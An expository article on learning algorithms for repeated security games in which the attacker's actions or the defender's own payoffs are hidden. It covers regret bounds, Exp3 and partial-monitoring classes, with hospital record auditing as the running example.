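# Learning to defend a repeated security game with states when the attacker's actions are hidden

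## Security games that repeat, with states and regret

A security game is a game-theoretic model of a defender who cannot protect everything at once and an attacker who chooses what to attack. If they play repeatedly, the defender can learn from experience. Online learning addresses how well the defender can learn. This branch of machine learning deals with sequential decisions and makes no assumptions about what comes next. In one example, the defender is a hospital that audits access to its patient records, and the attackers are some of its own staff.

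Hospitals let most clinical staff open most records, because refusing a legitimate request could harm a patient. Software flags suspicious accesses, and auditors review a subset of the alerts at the end of each audit cycle, according to *To Warn or Not to Warn* (2019). They could hardly review more, given the volume of accesses. *Get Your Workload in Order* (2018) uses access logs from Vanderbilt University Medical Center that contain 48.6 million accesses over 28 workdays in 2017. Some of the snooping that auditors miss is discovered later. OIPC's *Information and Privacy Commissioner confirms health authority updates following snooping incidents* (2026) describes an investigation in British Columbia that found 71 cases of snooping by 36 healthcare workers in connection with a single event, a 2025 festival. The British data protection regulator had received over 300 reports of unauthorised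 access from health organisations by mid-November 2026, according to ICO's *UK health sector warned to tackle medical record snooping* (2026).

Blocki, Christin and colleagues model this situation as a game in *Regret Minimizing Audits*. Each inspection takes staff time. Each violation that comes to light damages the hospital's reputation, and the damage is greater if a government audit or the press finds it before the hospital does. The hospital never learns whether the accesses it didn't inspect were proper.

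### From one round to many

Take a single audit cycle first. Suppose the records fall into two groups, those of celebrities and those of everyone else, and the auditors can cover only one group per cycle. Blum, Haghtalab and Procaccia, in *Learning to Play Stackelberg Security Games*, analyse a game of this shape. The defender chooses coverage probabilities p_1 and p_2, which here add up to 1. If the attacker goes for target i, the defender expects

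U(i) = p_i · c(i) + (1 − p_i) · u(i),

where c(i) is its payoff when target i is covered and u(i) its payoff when target i is not. In their example c is 0 and u is −1 for both targets. The attacker knows the probabilities, though not the day's draw, and attacks where its own expected payoff is highest. (A game in which one side commits to a strategy and the other responds is a Stackelberg game.)

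The best coverage depends on what the attacker wants. An insider who is equally curious about both groups targets the group the auditors check less often, so an even split is best, and the hospital loses 0.5 per cycle. An insider who cares only about celebrities will try their records however small the chance of success. If the hospital covers celebrities 99% of the time, it loses 0.01 per cycle against this insider, but 0.99 against the one with no preference. A hospital that does not know its employees' motives therefore cannot compute its best strategy, even if it knows its own payoffs.

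In a repeated game, the two sides play the same one-shot game T times. Each round is one audit cycle, which might be a day, a week or a quarter, and its payoff depends only on the actions in that round. *Adaptive Regret Minimization in Bounded-Memory Games* (Blocki, Datta and colleagues, 2018) points out that this is too simple for a hospital. A violation does more damage if others have been discovered recently. Staff also react to earlier rounds, so a rational employee may avoid violations for a while after a run of detections and punishments.

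A stochastic game has room for such effects. It consists of

- a set of defender actions and a set of attacker actions,
- a set of states,
- a payoff function P(σ, d, a), which gives the defender's payoff in state σ when the defender plays d and the attacker plays a,
- a transition function, which gives the probabilities of the next state from the current state and the two actions.

In each round both players act at the same time, the defender collects its payoff, and the game moves to a new state. Lloyd Shapley introduced these stochastic games in 1953. According to *On the complexity of computing Markov perfect equilibrium in general-sum stochastic games*, he also gave the first proof that the two-player zero-sum case has strategies that depend only on the current state and that neither player gains by abandoning. His proof concerns equilibrium rather than learning. Blocki and colleagues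 show that no learning algorithm can keep regret low in every stochastic game. The difficulty is that one early action may lead to a bad state with no way out, and a defender new to the game cannot know which action that is.

### Games with a bounded memory

Blocki and colleagues address this problem by limiting how far back the game's history matters. Both players observe an outcome after every round, such as whether a violation was detected. A bounded-memory game with memory m is a stochastic game with two further properties.

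1. Outcomes are independent. Given the two actions of round t, the probability of each outcome in round t does not depend on the outcomes of earlier rounds.
2. The state is the list of the last m outcomes, and nothing else.

The players may still base their actions on everything they remember, but once the actions are chosen, the outcome must not depend on history. Payoffs may depend on the state, so the hospital can lose more from a violation when the list already contains others. When m = 0, the list is empty and the game is an ordinary repeated game.

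Suppose the state records the outcomes of the last m = 3 cycles, newest first, with 1 for a cycle in which a violation came to light and 0 for a quiet one. This gives 2^3 = 8 states. From (1, 0, 0), a quiet cycle leads to (0, 1, 0), and two more quiet cycles lead to (0, 0, 0). A mistake by the defender therefore leaves no trace in the state after three cycles.

The independence condition is a real restriction for hospitals. It fits violations that auditors find in the cycle in which they happen, but fits badly when a patient complains three quarters after the snooping, because that quarter's outcome then depends on what an employee did long before.

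A fixed strategy assigns one action to each state and never changes. One example is to inspect heavily if at least two of the last three cycles revealed a violation, and lightly otherwise. With two actions and 8 states, there are 2^8 = 256 fixed strategies, few enough to list. With m = 10, there are 1,024 states and 2^1024 fixed strategies, a number with 309 digits.

### External regret

How should one judge a defender who started out ignorant of the attacker's motives? Its raw payoff says little, since a poor total may only mean that violations were frequent. Regret compares the defender with a simple alternative that faced the same attacks. In a repeated game, where a fixed strategy is a single action, average external regret over T rounds is

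R = max over d of (1/T) · Σ P(d, a_t) − (1/T) · Σ P(d_t, a_t),

where d_t and a_t are the actions that the defender and the attacker played in round t. If the auditors averaged 0.62 per cycle, and the best single action would have averaged 0.70 against the same violations, their regret is 0.08. A learning algorithm minimises regret if this figure tends to zero, or below, as T grows, whatever the attacker does.

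The formula does not include the attacker's payoffs, which is its main attraction for a hospital. Blocki and colleagues do not assume that employees are rational or that they break the rules with a fixed probability. In their setting, each of the defender's actions is a division of the inspection budget. If the best fixed division is 40% for celebrity records and 60% for the rest, the defender's results should approach what that division would have earned.

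The defender needs a weaker benchmark than the best sequence of actions in hindsight, because Blum and Mansour, in *Learning, Regret minimization, and Equilibria*, prove that no algorithm can guarantee a loss close to that of this sequence. With N actions, T rounds and losses between 0 and 1, in each round the adversary can give loss 0 to the action the algorithm is least likely to play and loss 1 to all others. The algorithm's expected loss is then at least T(1 − 1/N), while the best sequence loses nothing. They also show that the defender must randomise, because an attacker who can predict a deterministic defender can make it lose in every round, even though some single action would have lost in at most T/N rounds.

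The formula keeps the attacker's actions as they were. If the hospital had inspected heavily all year, some employees might have snooped less, and in a game with states the later payoffs would have differed as well. Regret for such games needs a definition that specifies how the attacker would have reacted.

### Learning with full information

Under full information, the defender learns after each round what each of its actions would have earned. It can work this out if it learns the attacker's action and knows its own payoff function. The standard method is randomized weighted majority, which Blum and Mansour credit to Littlestone and Warmuth. For losses of 0 or 1, it works as follows.

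1. Give each of the N actions a weight of 1.
2. Play each action with probability equal to its share of the total weight.
3. Multiply the weight of every action that would have incurred a loss by 1 − η, where η is a small learning rate. Leave the other weights alone and return to step 2.

*Get Your Workload in Order* lists four types of alert: the employee and patient share a surname, share a department, share an address, or live close to each other. Suppose a hospital spends each cycle's whole budget on one type, and η = 0.1. At the start, each type is chosen with probability 0.25. After the first cycle, the hospital learns that surname and department alerts would have been the wrong choice. Their weights each fall from 1 to 0.9, so the total falls from 4 to 3.8. The next probabilities are 0.237 for each of these two types and 0.263 for each of the others.

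The total weight also explains why the method works. In this cycle the defender had a 50% chance of a loss, and the total shrank by 0.1 × 50% = 5%. This holds in general: a large expected loss always removes a large part of the total. But the total can never fall below the weight of the best action, which is (1 − η) raised to the number of that action's losses. So the defender cannot lose much unless the best action does too. Taking logarithms gives

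expected loss ≤ (1 + η) · (loss of the best action) + (ln N)/η.

With η = √((ln N)/T), and T large enough to keep η below 1/2, total regret is at most 2√(T ln N). A small change to the update extends this bound to any losses between 0 and 1. The bound's dependence on T can't be improved much. If a fair coin decides in each round which of two actions incurs the loss, every algorithm has an expected loss of T/2, while the expected loss of the better action in hindsight is lower by an amount of order √T.

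### Learning from one's own payoff

Under bandit feedback, named after slot machines, the defender sees only the payoff of the action it played. *The Nonstochastic Multiarmed Bandit Problem* (Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues, 2002) gave the standard algorithm, Exp3. It uses payoffs between 0 and 1 and an exploration rate, here written μ. Each action has a weight that starts at 1, and W is the sum of the weights. Each round has four steps.

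1. Set the probability of action i to p_i = (1 − μ) · w_i/W + μ/N.
2. Draw an action from these probabilities, play it and observe its payoff x.
3. Estimate the payoff of the action played as x divided by its probability, and the payoff of every other action as 0.
4. Multiply each weight by exp(μ · estimate/N).

The term μ/N ensures that the algorithm keeps trying every action. Without it, the algorithm might stop choosing a good action after a few poor results and never detect that the action's results had improved.

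The division in step 3 is called importance weighting. An action with payoff x_i receives the estimate x_i/p_i with probability p_i, and 0 otherwise, so the expected estimate is

p_i · (x_i/p_i) + (1 − p_i) · 0 = x_i.

The estimate is unbiased: wrong in nearly every single round, and right on average.

In the example with four alert types, suppose that μ is now 0.2 and that after some cycles the weights are 5, 2, 2 and 1. The probabilities are then 0.45, 0.21, 0.21 and 0.13. The defender draws the fourth type, inspects it and receives a payoff of 0.65. The estimate is 0.65/0.13 = 5, so the weight grows by a factor of exp(0.2 × 5/4) = 1.284, and the next probabilities are about 0.439, 0.206, 0.206 and 0.150. If the defender had drawn the first type and received the same payoff, the estimate would have been only 1.44 and the factor 1.075. Dividing by the probability makes up for how much less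 often the fourth type is drawn. In 100 rounds at the original probabilities, the defender would draw the fourth type about 13 times and the first about 45 times. The estimates for each type would total about 65 (13 × 5 and 45 × 1.44), which is what either type would have earned if it had been inspected in all 100 rounds at 0.65 each.

Estimates as large as 5 for a payoff that cannot exceed 1 have high variance, which can approach 1/p_i. Auer and colleagues calculate that, as a result, the regret of Exp3 in a single run might reach the order of T^(3/4), even though its expected regret is far smaller. Their variant Exp3.P adds a bonus to the estimates of rarely played actions, which keeps regret near √T with high probability.

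| Feedback | Algorithm | Total regret at most | No algorithm can beat | Bound per round, N = 4, T = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full information | Weighted majority | 2√(T ln N) | order √T | 0.07 |
| Bandit | Exp3 (expected regret) | 2.63√(T N ln N) | order √(T N) | 0.20 |

Both bounds grow as √T, so the regret per round approaches zero in either case as T grows. Bandit feedback increases the bound by a factor of about √N, which matters little with four alert types. If the defender has 256 actions instead of four, the bound for weighted majority doubles, while the bound for Exp3 grows sixteenfold.

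These are worst-case guarantees, and they need many rounds to be useful. A hospital that audits daily completes 1,000 cycles in about four working years, but one that audits quarterly completes only 40 in a decade. For 40 rounds and four actions, the Exp3 bound is 0.98 per round, which is almost no guarantee because the worst possible regret is 1.

Blum and Mansour describe a simpler way to handle bandit feedback. The defender divides the T rounds into blocks, tries each action once at a random moment in every block, and passes the results to a full-information algorithm. These samples are also unbiased, but the rounds used for sampling raise regret to the order of T^(2/3). Exp3 is still used in auditing. *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents* (2026) considers an auditor who does not know what mix of agents it faces. The paper reduces the unlimited range of audit policies to a finite list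 and runs a bandit algorithm such as Exp3 on that list, with regret of order √T.

Exp3 assumes that the defender observes the payoff of each action right after taking it. Hospital auditors cannot always do this, because the loss from an audit cycle includes the violations they missed, and some of those are discovered years later or never.

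## What can be hidden from a defender: actions, payoffs and states

In game theory, a player has imperfect information if it cannot see everything that has happened in the game. For a defender this can mean several things. It may not know

- which action the attacker took,
- what payoff it received itself,
- what payoff its other actions would have brought,
- which state the game is in.

A hospital may lack all four. Other defenders lack only one or two, and what they can learn depends on which.

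### Four kinds of hidden information

*Partially-Observable Security Games for Automating Attack-Defense Analysis* (2022) divides the attacker's actions into those the defender can observe and those it cannot. In one example, the defender cannot detect the attacker tampering with memory, so it also misses the capability the attacker gains by doing so.

A player can see its opponent's action and still not know its own payoff. Li and Shamma (2017), in *Efficient Strategy Computation in Zero-Sum Asymmetric Repeated Games*, give the example of someone jamming a wireless sensor network. The jammer may see which channel the network uses but cannot measure the throughput there, so it does not know how much traffic it has blocked. Similarly, a company may know which file an intruder copied but not what the intruder will do with it, so it cannot tell how much it has lost.

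Under bandit feedback, the defender sees its own payoff but not what its other actions would have earned. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Online Learning in Stackelberg Security Games with Time-Varying Attack Intensities*, study a defender who faces several attackers. The number of attackers, their types and the number of targets each one strikes can all change from round to round, and the defender learns only its total payoff. Even if it saw which targets were hit, it could not work out what a different coverage would have earned, because the attackers would have responded by choosing other targets, and predicting those choices requires knowing the attackers' types. Chen and colleagues instead express the payoff of every candidate coverage in terms of the payoffs of a small set of basis strategies. The total payoff from each round then gives an unbiased estimate for every candidate,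 and expected regret grows only as √T.

The state can be hidden too. *BG-FlipIn* (2025) builds on FlipIt, a game in which two players compete for control of one resource, such as a server. Either player can take control by making a move, but each move lowers that player's payoff. A player does not know who controls the resource until it moves. In the intrusion game of *Automated Security Response through Online Learning with Adaptive Conjectures* (2024), the defender sees alerts from a detection system but is never certain that an attacker is present. The attacker sees everything the defender sees, plus the defender's past actions. The paper justifies this assumption partly by pointing to attacks by insiders.

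The attacker's payoffs can also be hidden, which is a separate problem. In the model of Chen and colleagues, the defender knows the payoffs of every type of attacker, but under bandit feedback it does not know which types it faced. Gan, Guo and colleagues (2019), in *Manipulating a Learning Defender and Ways to Counteract*, consider the opposite case, in which the defender sees how the attacker responds and learns the attacker's payoffs from the responses. They show that an attacker can defeat this method by responding untruthfully. The defender then usually ends up with a maximin strategy, the one with the best worst case, which it could have computed without knowing anything about the attacker. A defender can minimise external regret without knowing the attacker's payoffs, but it needs information about its own.

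### When a hidden action also hides the payoff

Suppose the defender knows its payoff function P(σ, d, a), the state σ and its own action d. If it also sees the attacker's action a, it can compute its payoff. If it sees only the outcome, it can still compute its payoff if every attacker action that could have produced that outcome gives the same payoff; otherwise, the payoff is unobservable.

Blocki and colleagues give a traffic example in which a police chief chooses high or low inspection and drivers choose whether to speed. The outcome is the level of inspection. Under low inspection, the chief's payoff is 0.2 if drivers speed and 1 if they don't, but the outcome is "low" in both cases. A chief who saw only the outcome would not know which payoff they had received that day.

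Whether a hospital has this problem depends on when it counts the harm. In *Regret Minimizing Audits*, Blocki and colleagues count a violation when someone detects it. In their example, employees commit 60 violations in one cycle. The auditors find 37, and another 12 come to light externally. The hospital can compute its payoff at the end of the cycle because the payoff depends only on these 49 violations and the cost of its inspections. The 11 undetected violations don't affect it. In *Audit Games*, Blocki, Christin and colleagues (2013) avoid the problem by assuming that an external source discovers every attack on a target that the defender did not audit.

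If a hospital counts harm when it occurs, all 60 violations add to its loss, so it cannot compute that loss from the 49 it knows about.

Counting losses on detection suits a hospital that wants to protect its reputation, because fines and bad publicity follow exposure, but it can also reward the hospital for not finding violations. In one loss function in *Regret Minimizing Audits*, a violation that outsiders detect causes twice the loss of one that the auditors find. If outsiders detect 30% of the violations that the auditors miss, the average loss from a missed violation is 0.3 × 2 = 0.6 times the loss from one the auditors find. External regret holds the violations fixed, which leaves out deterrence, so the best fixed level of inspection in this example is zero. Blocki and colleagues acknowledge that the economic and legal structure has to make auditing worthwhile for the organisation.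 If the hospital instead counts harm when it is done, the loss is the same whether or not anyone finds the violation. This removes the penalty for finding violations, but the hospital may then never see its own payoff.

### Thefts that nobody exposes

An example shows what a defender can still learn in that situation. Suppose an employee steals patient records from a hospital in 10% of rounds, and outsiders expose 30% of these thefts in the same round. The hospital has no other source of information. It loses 1 from each theft, whether or not the theft is exposed, and sees an exposure in 0.10 × 0.30 = 3% of rounds.

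If the hospital knows that 30% of thefts are exposed, it can count each exposure as 1/0.3 = 3.33 thefts and each round without one as zero. Exposures occur in 3% of rounds, so the expected count per round is 0.03 × 3.33 = 0.10, which is the true theft rate. Exp3 uses the same correction, called importance weighting. In 1,000 rounds the hospital should see about 30 exposures, from which it would estimate 100 thefts. The standard deviation is 5.4 for the number of exposures and therefore 18 for the estimated number of thefts. This estimate is imprecise, but the error per round shrinks as the number of rounds grows.

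If the hospital doesn't know the 30%, the same data fit other explanations equally well.

| Theft rate | Share of thefts exposed | Rounds with an exposure |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 100% | 3% |
| 6% | 50% | 3% |
| 10% | 30% | 3% |
| 100% | 3% | 3% |

For every row, the probability of a particular record with x exposures in T rounds is 0.03^x · 0.97^(T − x). More rounds let the hospital estimate the product of the two rates, 3%, more precisely, but not either rate separately. *Quantifying Spatial Under-reporting Disparities in Resident Crowdsourcing* (2022) similarly proves that the number of incidents observed through residents' reports does not determine the reporting rate.

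The explanations disagree about the quiet rounds. With a theft rate of 10%, the chance that a theft took place in a round in which the hospital saw nothing is

(0.10 × 0.70)/(1 − 0.03) = 0.072,

or about 7.2%. With a theft rate of 3% and full exposure, it is zero.

This matters once the hospital has a decision to make. Suppose it can seal the records for a round. The hospital loses 0.05 by sealing them, which prevents any theft but doesn't show whether anyone tried. If the theft rate is 10%, sealing is better, because the expected loss is 0.05 instead of 0.10. If the rate is 3%, leaving the records open is better. The data look the same in both cases, so any learning algorithm will on average seal the records in the same share x of rounds in both. Its regret per round is 0.05 · (1 − x) in the first case and 0.02 · x in the second. These are equal at x = 5/7, so every algorithm has regret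 of at least about 0.014 per round in one of the cases, however long it plays.

To separate the two rates, the hospital needs information from outside this loop. Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2023), in *How pervasive is corporate fraud?*, got such information for company fraud from the collapse of the audit firm Arthur Andersen. Its former clients came under much closer scrutiny from new auditors, regulators, investors and the press. According to the University of Toronto's *Two out of three corporate frauds go undetected, research finds*, these companies had three times as much detected fraud as others. If fraud was equally common in both groups, normal scrutiny detects a third of it, or less if the closer scrutiny also missed some. Dyck and colleagues estimate that about 10% of large listed companies commit securities fraud in an average year.

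A hospital could create a similar contrast on purpose by inspecting every access in 100 randomly chosen rounds. If it detects every theft in those rounds, it should find about ten at the higher rate and about three at the lower one.

### What states add

In a game with states, a theft that nobody exposes in its own round may still leave evidence. Suppose the state records whether a patient has an open complaint. After a quiet round, the next state contains a complaint with probability 40% if there was a theft and 5% if there was not. The hospital starts from the 7.2% chance of a hidden theft. If a complaint appears, Bayes' rule raises this to

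(0.072 × 0.40)/(0.072 × 0.40 + 0.928 × 0.05) = 0.38.

If no complaint appears, the chance falls to 4.7%. The state has served as delayed evidence about an action that the hospital never saw.

In bounded-memory games, the next state gives the defender no further clue about which action the attacker took, because states contain only outcomes that the defender has already observed. Two attacker actions that produce the same outcome therefore lead to the same next state. Any further clue would have to come from the attacker, who may behave differently after one action than after the other.

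How much the defender can learn from delayed evidence also depends on how well it knows how actions lead to states. In the example, a complaint follows about 7.5% of quiet rounds. That figure would be the same if hidden thefts were twice as common and each led to a complaint only 22.5% of the time. Tian, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Online Learning in Unknown Markov Games*, point out that a defender who can't observe the attacker's actions cannot learn the transition function, even with data from infinitely many episodes, because it sees only an average over whatever the attacker did.

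Epidemiologists face a similar problem. Infections cause later infections, so an unreported case can still affect later counts. Yet *A marginal moment matching approach for fitting endemic-epidemic models* (2020) finds that models with different reporting probabilities can fit the same series of counts almost identically. One simple remedy is to divide the counts by an assumed reporting probability. This is the same as the hospital's 1/0.3 correction, except that the hospital knew the probability.

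States also let a defender act now to see more later. *Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (Kazemipour, Parisi and colleagues, 2025) studies a single player whose payoff always exists but is not always visible. Whether the player sees it depends on a monitor with its own states. For example, the player may have to press a button first, or work in an area that has instruments. For a hospital, the equivalent might be installing new logging software, which reveals nothing about past accesses but makes violations in later cycles easier to find.

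Such an action can be worth taking even if it looks like a poor choice by itself. In an example from *Beyond Optimism* (2024), a player moves along a row of cells towards a payoff in the last one. It can press a button to turn on monitoring, which carries a penalty. The best strategy is to leave monitoring off and collect the payoff without seeing it, but the player must first turn monitoring on to discover this.

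Kazemipour and colleagues call a problem unsolvable if some payoffs stay hidden whatever the player does. They look for the strategy that does best in the worst of the problems the player cannot tell apart, where every payoff that can never be observed has its lowest possible value. In the theft example, the worst case is a theft in every round, so a hospital that followed this principle would always seal its records. But if the true theft rate is 3%, it would lose 0.02 per round indefinitely.

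### Two definitions of a hidden-action game

Blocki and colleagues define a game as having imperfect information if "players only observe the outcome" after a round "but not the actions taken during a round", and perfect information if they observe the actions too. This definition does not include payoffs, but in each round of a bounded-memory game, the players "observe an outcome and receive a reward". The paper's learning algorithms for hidden actions rely on the defender knowing its reward. One of them updates its estimates from "the observed outcomes and payoffs".

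Tian and colleagues call a game "unknown" if the defender does not see the attacker's actions and "informed" if it does. In an unknown game, "information flows to our player only through the revealed returns and state transitions" (a return is a payoff). In both kinds of game, the defender starts with no knowledge of the transition function.

The table compares these definitions with three of the other models.

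| Model | Attacker's action | Payoff received | Payoffs of other actions | State |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocki and colleagues, imperfect information | hidden | visible | hidden | visible |
| Tian and colleagues, unknown game | hidden | visible | hidden | visible |
| Chen and colleagues, bandit feedback | hidden | visible | hidden | none |
| Li and Shamma, uninformed player | visible | hidden | hidden | hidden |
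| Kazemipour and colleagues | no attacker | sometimes visible | hidden | visible |

Both definitions of a hidden-action game fit a hospital that counts harm only when it detects a theft, because the hospital can calculate its payoff from what it observes. If the hospital also counts undetected thefts, it has less information than either definition requires.

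## Learning from outcomes alone when the game has no state

A hospital that counts undetected thefts as losses never sees its own payoff, so it cannot run weighted majority or Exp3. Partial monitoring is the theory of repeated decisions made without seeing the payoff. It covers games without states, and its main result classifies them by how fast regret must grow.

### Losses and outcomes as matrices

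A partial-monitoring game consists of two matrices, each with one row per defender action and one column per attacker action. The loss matrix gives the defender's loss for each pair of actions, and the outcome matrix gives the outcome the defender observes. The defender knows both matrices before the first round. After each round, the defender sees the outcome but not the attacker's action or its own loss. The attacker is oblivious, meaning it fixes its whole sequence of actions in advance. Regret is external regret, as in ordinary repeated games.

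A hospital holds patient records that an employee may try to steal. In each round the hospital can ignore the risk, which loses 1 if there is an attack and 0 otherwise. Or it can protect the records by sealing them for the round, which always loses 0.2 because it slows clinical work. In one version of the game it can also order a forensic sweep, which closes the records system for the round and always loses 1.

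| Action | Loss with attack | Loss without attack | Version 1 | Version 2 | Version 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore | 1 | 0 | reveals nothing | reveals nothing | reveals nothing |
| Protect | 0.2 | 0.2 | reveals attacks | reveals nothing | reveals nothing |
| Sweep | 1 | 1 | unavailable | reveals attacks | unavailable |

Let q be the share of rounds with an attack. Always ignoring loses q per round on average, and always protecting loses 0.2. Ignoring is therefore the best fixed action when q is below 0.2, and protecting is best when q is above 0.2. An action's cell is the set of attack frequencies at which it is best. Two actions are neighbours if their cells share a border, as these two do at q = 0.2. (With three attacker actions, the possible frequencies form a triangle, and neighbours have cells that share an edge, not just a corner.) The sweep has no cell because protecting loses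 less at every frequency.

To find the best action, the defender has to know which side of each border it is on. It needs only the difference between the losses of the two neighbours, and it can sometimes estimate this difference even when it cannot estimate either loss. A pair of neighbours a and b is globally observable if there are numbers v(c, o), one for each action c and outcome o, such that for every attacker action i

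Σ over c of v(c, outcome of c against i) = loss of a against i − loss of b against i.

The defender can use these numbers for importance weighting. It chooses its actions at random, and when action c produces outcome o, it records v(c, o) divided by the probability of playing c. On average, this record equals the difference the defender wants to estimate. The pair a, b is locally observable if some v that works is zero for every action except a, b and any action whose losses are a weighted average of theirs.

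In all three versions, the loss from ignoring minus the loss from protecting is 0.8 with an attack and −0.2 without one.

- In version 1, set v to 0.8 when protecting reveals an attack, to −0.2 when it reveals none, and to 0 for ignoring. This uses only the two neighbours, so the pair is locally observable. A defender who protects with probability 0.25 would record 0.8/0.25 = 3.2 or −0.2/0.25 = −0.8 in the rounds in which it protects, and 0 in the others.
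- In version 2, the same numbers work if they belong to the sweep. The pair is globally observable. It is not locally observable, because neither neighbour reveals anything, and no average of (1, 0) and (0.2, 0.2) gives the sweep's losses, (1, 1).
- In version 3, the left side of the equation is the same with and without an attack, because no outcome depends on the attacker. The right side differs. No choice of numbers works, so the pair is not even globally observable.

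### The classification theorem

Lattimore and Szepesvári (2018) proved in *Cleaning up the neighborhood* that every game with finitely many actions and outcomes belongs to one of four classes. The table gives the rates for the best possible algorithm against the worst possible attacker, and rates marked "about" omit logarithmic factors.

| Class | Condition | Total regret | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
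| Trivial | One action is best at every frequency | 0 | Protecting costs nothing |
| Easy | All pairs of neighbours are locally observable | about √T | Version 1 |
| Hard | All pairs are globally observable, but some not locally | order T^(2/3) | Version 2 |
| Hopeless | Some pair is not globally observable | linear in T | Version 3 |

Nothing lies between these rates. A game cannot have a best possible regret of order T^(0.6), for example.

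*Toward a Classification of Finite Partial-Monitoring Games* (Antos, Bartók and colleagues, 2011) gives a quicker test for games with two attacker actions. The test lists the actions that have a cell in the order of their cells. If at least one of every two consecutive actions reveals attacks, the game is easy. If two consecutive actions both reveal nothing, the game is hard when some other action reveals attacks and hopeless when none does. The test puts the three versions in the same classes. In one of the paper's examples of an easy game, an orchard can either sell an apple or taste it. Selling a rotten apple or tasting a healthy one loses 1, but only tasting reveals whether the apple was rotten.

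### Why each class has its rate

The rates are easiest to derive for an attacker who attacks at random with a constant probability. Suppose the defender knows only that this probability is either 0.2 + Δ or 0.2 − Δ. Choosing wrongly between ignoring and protecting then adds Δ to the defender's expected loss per round. The defender needs on the order of 1/Δ² informative rounds to tell the two cases apart.

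In version 1, the defender learns by protecting. If protecting is the wrong action, it loses only Δ in each of these rounds. It needs about 1/Δ² of them, so learning adds about Δ · 1/Δ² = 1/Δ to its regret. Total regret also can't exceed ΔT, the loss from playing the wrong action in every round. As Δ grows, 1/Δ falls and ΔT rises, so the worst case is where the two are equal, at Δ = 1/√T, where both are √T.

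In version 2, the defender loses about 0.8 more in each informative round than by ignoring or protecting, however small Δ is. The total loss from learning is on the order of 1/Δ², while the loss from not learning is up to ΔT. These are equal when Δ is of order T^(−1/3), which makes both of order T^(2/3). A defender can reach this rate by sweeping at random in each round with a probability of about T^(−1/3). For 1,000 rounds, this probability is 0.1, which gives about 100 sweeps. The defender records the difference between ignoring and protecting as 0.8/0.1 = 8 when a sweep reveals an attack, and as −2 when it reveals none.

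In version 3, as with the thefts that nobody exposes, the defender sees the same thing whether the attacker attacks in every round or never attacks, though the two cases call for different actions. If the defender protects in a share x of rounds, its regret per round is 0.8 · (1 − x) when the attacker always attacks and 0.2x when it never does, so it is at least 0.16 in one of the two cases.

Ignoring constant factors, regret after a million rounds is 1,000 in an easy game and 10,000 in a hard one. In version 3, it is at least 160,000.

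A game's class can depend on how much the defender loses by gathering information. If the loss from a sweep in version 2 were 0.2 or less, sweeping would be at least as good as protecting, and the game would be easy. With any larger loss the game is hard, although the constant factor is small when the loss is just above 0.2. Lattimore and Szepesvári give a similar example of a spam filter that can classify an email or ask for help. The filter loses 1 for a wrong classification and c for asking, and it gets information only by asking. Its regret is about √T if 0 < c ≤ 1/2, and of order T^(2/3) if c > 1/2.

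An action can be useful even if it is never the only best one. Suppose the hospital in version 2 replaces the sweep with a partial seal that reveals attacks and loses 0.6 with an attack and 0.1 without. These losses are halfway between those of ignoring and protecting, so the partial seal is as good as the other two at q = 0.2 and worse than one of them at every other q. Antos and colleagues call such games degenerate and left them out of their classification. Lattimore and Szepesvári showed that the same rules classify them, which makes this game easy. Playing the partial seal has the same expected loss as tossing a fair coin to choose between ignoring and protecting. Whenever an algorithm would mix these two uninformative actions, it can therefore move equal probability from each to the partial seal and learn about attacks without increasing its expected loss.

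Two common approaches to bandit problems fail in hard games. An optimistic algorithm plays the action that would be best under the most favourable explanation of the data. Thompson sampling plays each action with the probability that it is the best one. Neither would order a sweep in version 2, because the defender knows from the start that a sweep is never best. *Linear Partial Monitoring for Sequential Decision Making* (Kirschner, Lattimore and Krause, 2023) gives a method that instead chooses action probabilities to minimise the squared estimated regret divided by the information the defender expects to gain. This method can play an action with high estimated regret if the action reveals enough. When the environment is random rather than adversarial, the method comes close to the best possible rate in every class of games.

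The rates give little information about how many rounds a defender needs. *Exploration by Optimisation in Partial Monitoring* (Lattimore and Szepesvári, 2019) gives a general algorithm for easy games without degenerate actions, with expected regret of at most 2m · k^(3/2) · √(3T ln k). Here k is the number of defender actions and m is the largest number of different outcomes that one action can have. Both are 2 in version 1, so the bound is about 16.3√T. But a defender who protects in every round never has regret above 0.2T, and the algorithm's guarantee is better than that only after about 6,650 rounds, or 18 years of daily decisions. A method designed for this game could have a smaller constant.

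### A weaker benchmark for hopeless games

In version 3, a hospital that always protects has a regret of 0.2 per round if nobody ever attacks, even though always protecting seems sensible. The benchmark is a defender who knew there would be no attacks, which no algorithm could have known.

Rustichini proposed a different benchmark in 1999, and Mannor, Perchet and Stoltz developed it further in 2014. It works as follows.

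1. Take the true frequencies of the attacker's actions, and work out how often each defender action would have produced each outcome against them.
2. Find all other frequencies that would have produced the same outcomes equally often.
3. For each defender strategy, including random mixtures of actions, find its highest average loss over all of these frequencies.
4. The benchmark is the strategy for which this worst loss is lowest.

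The benchmark is thus the lowest worst-case loss the defender could achieve with all the information available from trying every action. In version 3, every attack frequency from 0 to 1 is consistent with the outcomes. A defender who protects with probability x loses at most (1 − x) · 1 + 0.2x = 1 − 0.8x, which is lowest at x = 1. The benchmark is therefore a loss of 0.2, and always protecting has no regret against it. In versions 1 and 2, the outcomes determine the attack frequency, so the benchmark is the usual one.

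The new benchmark matters most when the defender can observe part of what it needs. Suppose there are two kinds of theft. One always comes to light and loses 1 if the hospital ignored the risk. The other never comes to light and loses 0.15. Protecting still loses 0.2. If thefts of the first kind occur in 3% of rounds, the worst consistent case is a hidden theft in all the others, and ignoring loses at most

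0.03 + 0.97 × 0.15 = 0.176.

That is less than 0.2, so the benchmark is to ignore the risk. If thefts of the first kind occur in 10% of rounds, the figure is 0.235, and the benchmark is to protect. The benchmark changes at about 5.9%. A hospital can learn from its own records whether it is above or below this threshold, although it will never know how many hidden thefts there were.

This makes the aim achievable but less ambitious. If hidden thefts are rare, a hospital that meets the benchmark may keep losing 0.2 per round by protecting its records when it could safely ignore the risk. According to Lattimore and Szepesvári's 2018 paper, Mannor and colleagues proved rates for this kind of regret that hold for a finite number of rounds. But these rates are slower than the best possible in games where ordinary regret can vanish.

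### Regret Minimizing Audits

Blocki and colleagues designed the algorithm Regret Minimizing Audits (RMA) for a hospital that counts violations when they come to light. The hospital can calculate the payoff of the inspections it carried out, so it could run Exp3. Unlike Exp3, RMA also uses what the hospital can infer about other numbers of inspections. If 30 inspections find three violations, the hospital can infer something about what 10 or 60 would have found.

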